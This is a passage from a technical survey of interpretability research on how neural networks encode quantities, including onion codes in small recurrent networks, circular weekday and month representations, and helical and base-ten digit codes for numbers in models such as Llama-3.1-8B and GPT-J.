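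The probe's score also shows that the activations contained more than the averaging coordinate above, because a linear fit to n/(n + 1) alone reaches an R² of at most 0.86 over counts from 3 to 15. This range is too narrow to show whether the code saturates at a hundred or a thousand repeats, where the theorem predicts problems.

### Sequences stored at different scales

In the examples so far, storing a quantity as length causes a loss of information. Some small recurrent networks rely on length to solve their task. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single state vector, which it updates at each step. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, the gate z, controls the update:

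new state = (1 − z) · old state + z · new content

They trained these networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. At the end of the input, the state has to contain the whole sequence. They asked how the state records which token came at which position.

Their first guess was that each position had its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. They learned a rotation of the state and an assignment of its dimensions to positions, then swapped one or more positions' dimensions with those from another sequence. If the guess was right, the network would repeat the original sequence with only those tokens changed. They next tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended output:

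| Coordinates in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without intervention | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap subspaces for single positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap subspaces for neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Replace a token at a learned scale | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Networks with 512 or 1,024 coordinates had a linear subspace for each position. At 256 coordinates, and partly at 128, each subspace held a pair of positions. The paper's introduction also lists 128 among the sizes with a subspace per position, but intervening on single-position subspaces worked only 1% of the time at that size. Both linear interventions failed at the two smallest sizes, even though those networks could do the task.

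In the 64-coordinate network, the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on. This suggested that each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation and built a toy version in which each scale is 0.4 times the previous one. For the sequence a, b, c, the state is:

state = 1·a + 0.4·b + 0.16·c

The largest contribution comes from a, so the network outputs a. It then receives its own output as the next input and subtracts a from the state. The largest contribution now comes from b, and the process repeats. This method works for any factor below 0.5, because each token then outweighs all later ones combined. All five trained toy networks made no errors.

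The intervention that worked on the small GRUs follows the same logic. To replace the token at position j, Csordás and colleagues added the difference between learned vectors for the new and old tokens, multiplied by a scale that depended on j:

new state = state + scale(j) · (new token − old token)

The scale was a learned mixture of an exponential and a linear function of j, with separate values for each coordinate. Holding fixed the parameters that control how the scale changes with position reduced accuracy at 64 coordinates from 87% to 21%.

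No linear subspace can isolate a position in the toy version, because a token has the same direction wherever it appears. A projection that ignored the second token would give the same result for 0.4 times every possible token vector. It would then also give the same result for every token vector at full length, so it could not distinguish first tokens either. Removing the direction for the token *a* likewise removes *a* from every position.

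Trained GRUs are less regular, since their coordinates can have different scales, but standard probes failed on them too. At 64 coordinates, a linear probe recovered whole sequences only 1% of the time and an MLP probe only 4%. A probe that removed one token at a time, as the network does, recovered 97%. Someone relying on the MLP probe would have wrongly concluded that the information was missing.

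The onion intervention also worked on the large networks, so its success alone doesn't show that a network stores positions by scale. Csordás and colleagues think it can imitate the larger networks' subspaces because the gates in those networks also close in order. The case for onion codes in the small networks therefore also depends on the failure of the linear interventions. A weakness in the method doesn't fully explain that failure, because swapping pairs worked 95% of the time when the researchers trained 64-coordinate GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. These networks could not remove tokens one at a time, and they learned linear codes instead.

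To store 30 symbols in nine positions, an onion code needs only 30 directions at nine scales, whereas separate subspaces require the network to distinguish 270 combinations. The scale saturates as a code for position because it approaches zero at later positions. The network can still read those positions because it removes the larger contributions first, and because floating-point numbers keep their relative precision when they are small. Csordás and colleagues found that 16-bit numbers were precise enough.

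They suspected that transformers could learn similar codes but did not test any. The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists a concentric code of this kind only for the GRUs. Normalisation would not rule out such a code in a transformer, because rescaling a + 0.4·b preserves the ratio between the two parts. But the code is less necessary in a transformer, since attention can look up earlier tokens directly and the sequence does not have to be packed into one vector.

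The nearest evidence from transformers concerns the length of the whole activation. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed either the length or the direction of activations in Pythia-410M, moving them the same distance each way. Changing the direction damaged next-token prediction up to 43 times more. But for one size of change, changing the length cut accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changing the direction cut it only to 87.9%.

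Vardhan and Teja also found that activations were longer for words deeper in a sentence's grammatical tree. They argue that the model uses length to track this depth, a graded quantity. But the correlation was only 0.14, so length accounts for about 2% of the variance in depth. Disturbing the length at every token in eight layers could also harm agreement in other ways. In TinyLlama, which uses a different form of normalisation, the effect on next-token prediction reversed, and changes of length did about five times more damage than small changes of direction.

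## Circular codes for weekdays and months

Every code so far has had two ends, even where one of them was a limit that the values never reach. A week has no ends. Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, and no evenly spaced line can show that. A circular code uses two directions, u and v, at right angles to each other, and turns each value into an angle:

h(x) = c + r·cos(2πx/n)·u + r·sin(2πx/n)·v

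Here n is the number of values in the cycle (7 for weekdays, 12 for months), r is the radius, and c again includes everything that does not depend on x. Adding n to x gives the same point. Successive weekdays are about 51.4 degrees apart on the circle. The distance between neighbouring days is 0.87r, between days two apart 1.56r, and between days three apart 1.95r.

Encoding weekdays along a single direction requires either cutting the weekly cycle or folding it. Cutting it between Sunday and Monday puts those days six steps apart, and starting with a different day only moves the cut. Folding it interleaves the two halves of the week: Monday, Sunday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Friday, Thursday. This keeps neighbouring days within two places of each other, but puts Sunday closer to Tuesday than to Saturday. Projecting a circular code onto one direction folds it in a similar way. Along the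 direction from the centre to Monday, the values in units of the circle's radius are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday.

A linear probe for the day's number fails for the same reason. If the days lie on a perfect circle and are numbered from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, the probe's R² is 0.66, and it outputs 5.0 for Sunday, less than for Friday (5.8) or Saturday (6.2). But two linear probes, one for the cosine of the day's angle and one for the sine, together recover the day exactly.

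A circle would also suit calendar arithmetic. Going k days ahead is a rotation by k sevenths of a turn from any starting day, and the step from Sunday to Monday is like any other. A network can rotate a point by multiplying and adding coordinates:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

Small transformers trained only on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, use this circular method or a related one. Researchers who found circles of weekdays in language models therefore had some reason to expect the same method there.

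### Features that need two dimensions

Two unrelated features also span a plane, so a plane is not enough to make a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues defined what else it takes. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

- Separable: the parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
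- Mixture: some share of the distribution lies in fewer dimensions and does not overlap the rest. Their example is a code that gives each breed of dog its own direction, with only one active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation can split it. Points spread evenly around a circle form an irreducible feature because, however the axes are rotated, knowing a point's cosine leaves at most two possible values for its sine, and no straight line passes through more than two of the points.

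Real activations scatter, so Engels and colleagues replaced the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

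Neither score is much help in determining whether the points fill the circle. Under a strict reading of the definition, seven exact points are a mixture, since a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution. But with the band width that Engels and colleagues used, the seven points would have a mixture index of 0.29, compared with 0.22 for an evenly filled ring. With some scatter, the points would be hard to tell apart from the ring.

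Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features. Two dictionary vectors are enough to span a circle, but both would have to be active for most points on it, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large dictionary instead tends to learn many vectors spread around the circle, each active over a short arc. These vectors resemble one another, so a clustering algorithm should group them. The team rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and computed both scores on pairs of successive principal components.

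Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. They inspected half of the clusters by eye and found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all the clusters by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index, weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Months fell to 105th when the scores were combined differently, so the evidence for them is weaker. In Mistral 7B, a search of some 2,000 clusters found circles only for weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues could not say whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

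### Changing the starting day

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 got 10 and 8 right, about what guessing would give, even though it has both circles.

For the intervention, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the first five principal components to the cosine and sine of the starting day. They replaced the activation at that day's token with its average over all prompts, except in the plane of the circle, where they put the point for a different day. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as patching the whole activation. The plane found with the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as the fitted one at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. It also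 worked at layer 6, where the plane fitted at layer 8 had no effect. After testing points inside and outside the circle, they concluded that the model reads the day from the angle.

This is good evidence that later layers get the starting day from the plane, but it does not show that they rotate anything. If they used the plane only to look up which of seven days the question named, swapping Monday's point for Thursday's would change the answer in the same way.

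The answer is also represented on a circle. In layer 25 of Mistral 7B, this circle becomes very clear once regression removes what the starting day and the number of days each explain, though it does not appear in the first two principal components. Based on this, Engels and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the model might use trigonometry to find the answer.

### Six plus eight

Two years later, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B and found a different method. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February. It does the same for weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock.

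The model's mistakes gave a first hint. If it rotated a point around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. The table shows its accuracy by the sum of the two numbers, counting January and Monday as 1:

| Sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Between one and two cycles | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
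| Between two and three cycles | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

The pattern depends on the model or the prompt, which weakens the hint. For questions about one to twelve months ahead, Feucht and colleagues' figures imply that Llama-3.1-8B got about two thirds of the answers right when the count ran past December. Engels and colleagues, who used a different prompt and considered only month names as answers, found that the slightly older Llama 3 8B got 77 of 78 such questions right. Mistral 7B made 19 errors on the months, 17 of which were one month too early. A rotation that falls short and a sum that is off by one would both produce such errors.

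Patching gives much stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues first found a small set of directions that carry the result at the last token of each kind of prompt, using the same kind of trained swap that Juan and colleagues applied to sums in text and images. They then patched the result from one kind of prompt into another. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into any question about months, the model tended to answer February. Around layer 18, this worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching, and at least 40% of the time for each of the three cycles.

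In the other direction, patching the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14. Across such tests, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. Some answers were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, perhaps because calendar sums never need a hundreds digit. The sums 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced different numbers after patching. A code for position on a twelve-month circle would not have distinguished them. Even when the model answered a month question incorrectly, patching often revealed the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

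The addition happens in the MLP of layer 18. Just before it, Feucht and colleagues could swap the starting month or the number of months separately, with over 95% success. Just after it, success in swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer as a whole almost perfectly. They identified 28 of the MLP's neurons (0.2%) whose outputs point strongly along the directions that carry the result of ordinary addition. These 28 included all the neurons that met the same standard for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours. Switching the 28 off reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons' outputs form waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, among other periods, which suits decimal numbers but not a seven-day week.

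The circle for the starting month is present at that month's token in most layers. At the last token, where the model does the addition, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, at least four layers after the sum is computed. This delay alone would be modest evidence, because they searched only the first five principal components and could have missed an earlier circle. In Mistral 7B, the answer's circle did not show in the first two components until Engels and colleagues removed other information. But the evidence from two-way patching does not depend on where the circle appears.

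So this model does not use the circle of months to do the addition. It may still use the circle to identify the starting month, as the earlier interventions suggest, and the circle reappears once the model has an answer. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February, the step where it has to handle the cycle. They also studied only one model and questions that look forward in time, so Mistral 7B could work differently.

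### Circles from word statistics

If models don't use the circle for arithmetic, its formation needs another explanation. Two studies from 2026 derive the circle from how often words occur together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* starts from the observation that how often two months occur near each other in text, compared with chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January is associated with February about as strongly as June is with July.

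Let C(k) be the strength of this association for months k apart. A table of C for all pairs of months has a special property. Multiplying it by a wave that completes one cycle a year gives back the same wave, scaled by a constant λ:

Σⱼ C(i − j)·cos(2πj/12) = λ·cos(2πi/12), where λ = Σₖ C(k)·cos(2πk/12)

A sine wave gives the same λ as the cosine wave. Simple word-vector models learn the strongest patterns in such a table, and each pattern becomes a principal component of the vectors. Month i therefore has coordinates √λ·cos(2πi/12) and √λ·sin(2πi/12), up to a common factor, so the twelve months form a circle.

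Waves with two, three or more cycles a year also fit the table. If the association fades slowly and exponentially with the interval, their amplitudes are about a half, a third and so on of the first wave's. The months then lie on a loop that bends into further dimensions and looks like a flat circle only in its two largest components. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, had noticed such bending in Mistral 7B, where the circles of weekdays and months also extend into a third principal component that two-dimensional plots leave out.

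The circle does not depend on months appearing together. The *Symmetry* study took a table of associations among 25,000 words in English Wikipedia and removed every association between two months. Word vectors computed from the rest still put the months in a circle in the right order, with "May" left out because it has other meanings. Words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often with some months than with others. A handful of strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words did not restore it.

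*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reaches a similar conclusion by studying a small network that is short of space. The network was trained to compress lists of which words appear in a passage, from 10,000 possible words to 1,000 numbers, and then to restore the lists. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" pointing the same way as "December". This overlap is useful because a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". If all the months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel out.

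When the network had more room, the months no longer had to overlap. Their directions moved towards right angles to one another and the circle disappeared, so a circle of this kind is a by-product of compression.

The same paper shows that circles can also form because a network uses them to calculate. In a small network trained on modular addition, no two numbers occur together more often than any others, so word statistics cannot explain the circles that appear. Keeping only the directions for the relevant sines and cosines left the network's accuracy at 94%, and removing them reduced it to 3%. Both kinds of circle look alike in a plot, and only an intervention like this one shows whether the network computes with them.

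Word statistics would explain why GPT-2 has a circle of months that it cannot use for arithmetic, and why Llama-3.1-8B has one but adds in base ten. Both studies measured months, so extending their account to weekdays is a natural extrapolation. The theory also doesn't fully account for a language model, which adjusts its vectors to context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer.

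### The gaps between the days

On a circle drawn through the seven weekdays, the points between the days may or may not mean anything. If the circle is continuous, the point halfway from Monday to Tuesday would represent midnight between the two days, or perhaps uncertainty about which day it is. Engels and colleagues found some support for the continuous reading. The activations for weekday names formed seven clusters with nothing in between, but in layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. They concluded that the model's circles reflect a continuous notion of time.

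Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found more support in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a smooth curve through the weekday centroids in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's answers changed smoothly as they moved activations along it.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested the continuous reading directly, mainly in the same model. They fitted the same kind of curve at layer 2, moved the activation at the weekday token around it in equal steps, and recorded the output at the end of sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When they moved the activation at layer 28 instead, the change was smoother.

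Gupta and colleagues explain the difference by the number of layers that follow the change. After a change at layer 2, many layers can amplify or suppress it, and the steps did grow sharper from layer to layer. After a change at layer 28, little processing remains, so a smooth movement passes almost directly into the output. If this explanation is right, Wurgaft and colleagues measured the smoothness of the last few layers, and their result provides little evidence about how the rest of the model treats the arcs. Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast between layers when they used Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts.

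They also measured how much a very small change at layer 2 alters later activations. Earlier work had found that activations produced by real text often lie in regions where such changes have little effect. Around the ring, Gupta and colleagues found seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each weekday. The regions continue inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. This table shows the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days:

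| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large ratios are all for changes along the ring. Any system that must choose between Monday and Tuesday will be most sensitive at the boundary between them, even if the code it reads is continuous. Gupta and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing sentences after which the model was unlikely to name a weekday. They also repeated the measurement with the weekday names excluded from the output, and the seven peaks shrank but remained. The steps already appear in the residual stream, so the softmax cannot be their only cause, but later layers could still be sorting a continuous code into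 seven categories. The small ratios in other directions are better evidence that the days themselves are special, but they are absent in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity marks the regions that real text occupies.

The tests with time of day are more informative. They used sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday" with 22 different hours. If the ring recorded time continuously, an activation for a time near midnight would lie almost halfway to the next day, about 26 degrees from the day's centroid. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The shifts went in the expected direction, with early times closer to the day before, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

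The model represents the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays. The main direction for clock time is at 88 degrees to that plane. To test which part the model uses, Gupta and colleagues took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation along the ring, halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours (about 1.2 minutes). Moving the activation equally far along the off-ring part of the late-minus-early difference changed it by one to two hours. This is strong evidence against the claim that this model uses the ring to predict the time. Gupta and colleagues did not report repeating the steering on Mistral 7B, which Engels and colleagues had used.

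Sentences that were uncertain about the day did not fill the arcs either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", the activation at the end lay near the spoke of one of the two days. It moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain, and usually lay near the other day's spoke once the sentence favoured that day. At an even split, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence committed to one day. An average of the two days' activations would also lie closer to the centre, but halfway between the spokes. The result is least clear for neighbouring days, whose clusters were too close together to separate cleanly. The arcs between neighbouring days are also the ones that matter most here.

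Finally, Gupta and colleagues examined tens of thousands of 16-token excerpts from ordinary web text, each ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 radii, not much less than the distance between neighbouring days, so the arcs did not look empty at first. Most of this scatter was common to all seven days. To remove it, they replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes any shift that the context gives to every day alike, but not movement around the ring. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters.

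This test is limited because many of the excerpts contain nothing that could move the activation along an arc. English often gives the time after the day, as in "Monday night", but the excerpts stop at "Monday", and an activation in these models depends only on the text up to its token. The sentences with explicit clock times do not have this problem, and they gave the same result.

The weekday names in Llama-3.1-8B are better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle than as a continuous ring. The order around the circle is real, and Gupta and colleagues do not dispute it. They reject only the assumption that a point has a meaning just because the fitted curve passes through it. Modell and colleagues' formal theory does not depend on that assumption. In that theory, a feature's representation has the same topology as its set of values, so a feature with seven values gives seven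 points.

These tests do not address some of the evidence for the continuous reading. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found activations for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and for "winter" between December and January, so real words do occupy some of the arcs. Co-occurrence could explain these positions even if the model does not represent intermediate times, since "winter" appears with both December and January.

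The reading is more plausible for quantities that have values in between. Modell and colleagues took vectors for every date from 1 January to 31 December from one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. The vectors formed a rough loop, with thirty dates in the stretch from the middle of January to the middle of February. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays may be unusually likely to look discrete, and leave continuous quantities such as colour to future work.

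## Helical and digit-based codes for numbers

A helical code can record a number's size along a line and its final digit on a circle. It also suits base-ten addition, which Llama-3.1-8B uses even for calculations with months.

### The generalised helix

A line plus one circle makes an ordinary helix, the shape of a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a generalised helix, in which several circles share one straight component:

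h(a) = c + a·v + the sum over T of [cos(2πa/T)·p + sin(2πa/T)·q], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The vector v is fixed, and each period T has its own fixed vectors p and q. The period-10 circle gives the final digit of a. The period-5 circle gives the remainder after division by 5, and the period-100 circle gives the last two digits. With a period of 2, the sine is zero for every whole number, so that "circle" is just two points, one for odd numbers and one for even. These are the components for three numbers, with each circle's cosine first and its sine second:

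| Component | 27 | 37 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 27 | 37 | 28 |
| Period 2 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Period 5 | −0.81, 0.59 | −0.81, 0.59 | −0.81, −0.59 |
| Period 10 | −0.31, −0.95 | −0.31, −0.95 | 0.31, −0.95 |
| Period 100 | −0.13, 0.99 | −0.68, 0.73 | −0.19, 0.98 |

The numbers 27 and 37 have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, because they differ by 10, a multiple of all three periods. They differ only in the straight component and on the period-100 circle. The numbers 27 and 28 are one step apart on the line and nearly coincide on the period-100 circle, but they are at opposite points on the period-2 circle and well apart on the circles with periods 5 and 10.

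### Addition by rotation

On the straight component, a network can add 27 and 37 directly. On each circle, adding means rotating, as with weekdays, so the two angles add up and the angle-addition formulas give the coordinates of the sum.

For period 10, both 27 and 37 have the coordinates (−0.309, −0.951). Their sum therefore has:

cosine = (−0.309)² − (−0.951)² = −0.81

sine = 2 × (−0.309) × (−0.951) = 0.59

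This point is at 144 degrees, four tenths of a turn, so the final digit is 4. On the period-100 circle, the angles of 97.2 and 133.2 degrees add up to 230.4 degrees, or 64 hundredths of a turn. There is no separate carrying step because the period-100 angle already includes the units.

To get an answer from these points, later layers can take their dot products with the points for each candidate answer. On each circle, this gives the cosine of the angle between the two points. If all the circles have the same radius, the candidates score as follows:

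| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 65 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 66 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 74 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The correct answer scores highest, and the numbers 10 away from it score next highest. A model that adds this way should therefore be off by 10 more often than by 1.

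Using several circles also means no single component has to be precise. On the period-100 circle alone, neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 1.8 degrees could change the answer. If the period-10 circle gives the final digit, the period-100 circle only has to separate numbers that are ten apart, so it can be off by almost 18 degrees. The numbers 64 and 164 coincide on all four circles, so the straight component has to separate them, but it can be off by almost 50.

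Multiplying the coordinates is the difficult step. Adding two activations adds their points on each circle, which gives a point whose angle is halfway between the two angles instead of their sum. A network has to approximate the products with the nonlinear functions in its MLPs.

### Patching a fitted helix into GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They studied GPT-J most closely because its MLPs are simpler. They took GPT-J's activations after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a wave of each period contributes to a pattern. The spectrum had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, though the peak at 2 disappeared when they included 361. The first principal component changed almost linearly with the number from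 0 to 99, but over the longer range it jumped at 100. They concluded that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently and limited their helix model to numbers from 0 to 99.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they fitted it to the activations at the token for the first number. They then ran the model on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activation with the fitted point for the original one. The score is how much this raised the logit of the original answer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, at the layer where it worked best. For comparison, they patched in the real activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a ninth-degree polynomial in a:

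| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

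For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the full activation, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the helical form is approximately right. The helix also outperformed PCA on numbers left out of the fitting. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

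PCA does better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, from which Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the number code may have further structure that addition does not need. The equation is the strongest evidence for this, since the model only has to copy *a*. For rounded division by 5, the polynomial does as well as the helix, which suggests that this task relies mainly on approximate size.

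The line may still matter despite the small gap between the helix and the circles alone, because the circles can imitate much of it. Over the range 0 to 99, the period-100 sine has a correlation of −0.78 with the number a itself. The numbers also go round the period-100 circle only once before the break at 100, so the data can't show whether the code repeats every hundred. A smooth open curve might fit just as well. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted this circle without numbers ending in 3, the missing numbers landed about where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. This shows that the curve is smooth but not that it closes.

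### Evidence that models rotate

A nine-component helix in a + b fitted GPT-J's activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, better than 27 principal components did in some layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the codes for a and b to this token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the code for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. About 1% of the model's MLP neurons were enough to solve 80% of the prompts, and the inputs to these neurons varied periodically with a, b and a + b.

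They call this the Clock algorithm, after the method other researchers had found in small transformers trained on modular addition. However, they could not isolate the step that would multiply sines and cosines, so the rotation remains a hypothesis. They also mention a rival account by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, in which individual neurons apply many separate heuristics. If enough neurons each responded to a particular final digit or range of answers, together they could also place the answer on a helix. The helix in a + b worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B, which may use additional methods.

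GPT-J's mistakes fit the helix better than they fit a line. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more likely to come from sums that required carrying, which counts against Kantamneni and Tegmark's initial suspicion that the model was failing to carry. They also found that the logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the model promotes the answers 10 above and below the correct one, as expected from the scores for 64 and 74.

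### The accuracy of a purely linear adder

Adding along a line would need no multiplication, so it is not obvious why a model would use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that circles protect against errors. They fitted a line to GPT-J's codes for 0 to 99, using the first 50 principal components, with an R² of 0.997. When they added positions along this line and took the nearest number as the answer, they got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

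The R² alone is nearly enough to predict this result. On the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 1.6. If the errors in the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, their sum has a typical error of 2.2 and rounds to the right integer 18% of the time. For the rounded sum to be right 80% of the time, the line would need an R² of about 0.9999.

The experiment shows that GPT-J could not add accurately using this particular line. A model that relied on a line might have learned a more precise one, so the result does not explain why training produced circles. But the redundancy of the circles makes the conjecture plausible.

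### Separate circles for separate digits

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, also started from the kinds of errors that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in a single digit, it was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model were comparing noisy estimates of the numbers' sizes, it should have made by far the fewest errors on pairs that differed in the hundreds.

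They tested for a separate circle for each digit, using the numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each digit d, they fitted two linear functions of the activation to cos(2πd/10) and sin(2πd/10), then converted the resulting angle back into a digit. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, these probes recovered every digit of a held-out number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. They tried other bases in the same way:

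| Base | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67% | 6% | 7% | 91% | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 5% | 8% | 92% | 12% | 4% | 0% |

In base 2,000, the whole number is a single digit on one large circle. Neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the probe would probably fail even if the model had such a circle. The results for bases 9 and 11 are more informative because those probes need about the same precision as the base-10 probe. Base 5 may do fairly well because the remainder after division by 5 depends only on the final decimal digit. Levy and Geva also found that linear probes were less effective at predicting values, but they don't give figures.

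A digit code of this kind is nearly the same as a helix. If the tens digit has its own circle, its angle stays fixed from 30 to 39 and jumps 36 degrees at 40. On the helix's period-100 circle, the angle moves 3.6 degrees with every number. From 30 to 39 it stays within 16.2 degrees of the middle of the range, and the digit would change only at 18 degrees. A tens-digit probe could therefore decode either code perfectly, so its accuracy does not show which one the model uses.

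To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3, which should change the digit by 5. If they moved the tens digit, for example, the model should answer 325. It gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A linear intervention aimed at a specific number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but most attempts missed. One possible reason is that changing the units digit by 5 should also switch the number between odd and even. If the model has a separate period-2 component, as the helix does, the intervention would leave it unchanged, so it would still encode the old parity.

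### What probes gain from a sinusoidal form

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, describes a probe that can find the periods for itself. It gives every candidate number n from 0 to 999 a score and picks the highest:

score(n) = the sum over j of Aⱼ · sin(fⱼ·n + φⱼ) · (wⱼ·h)

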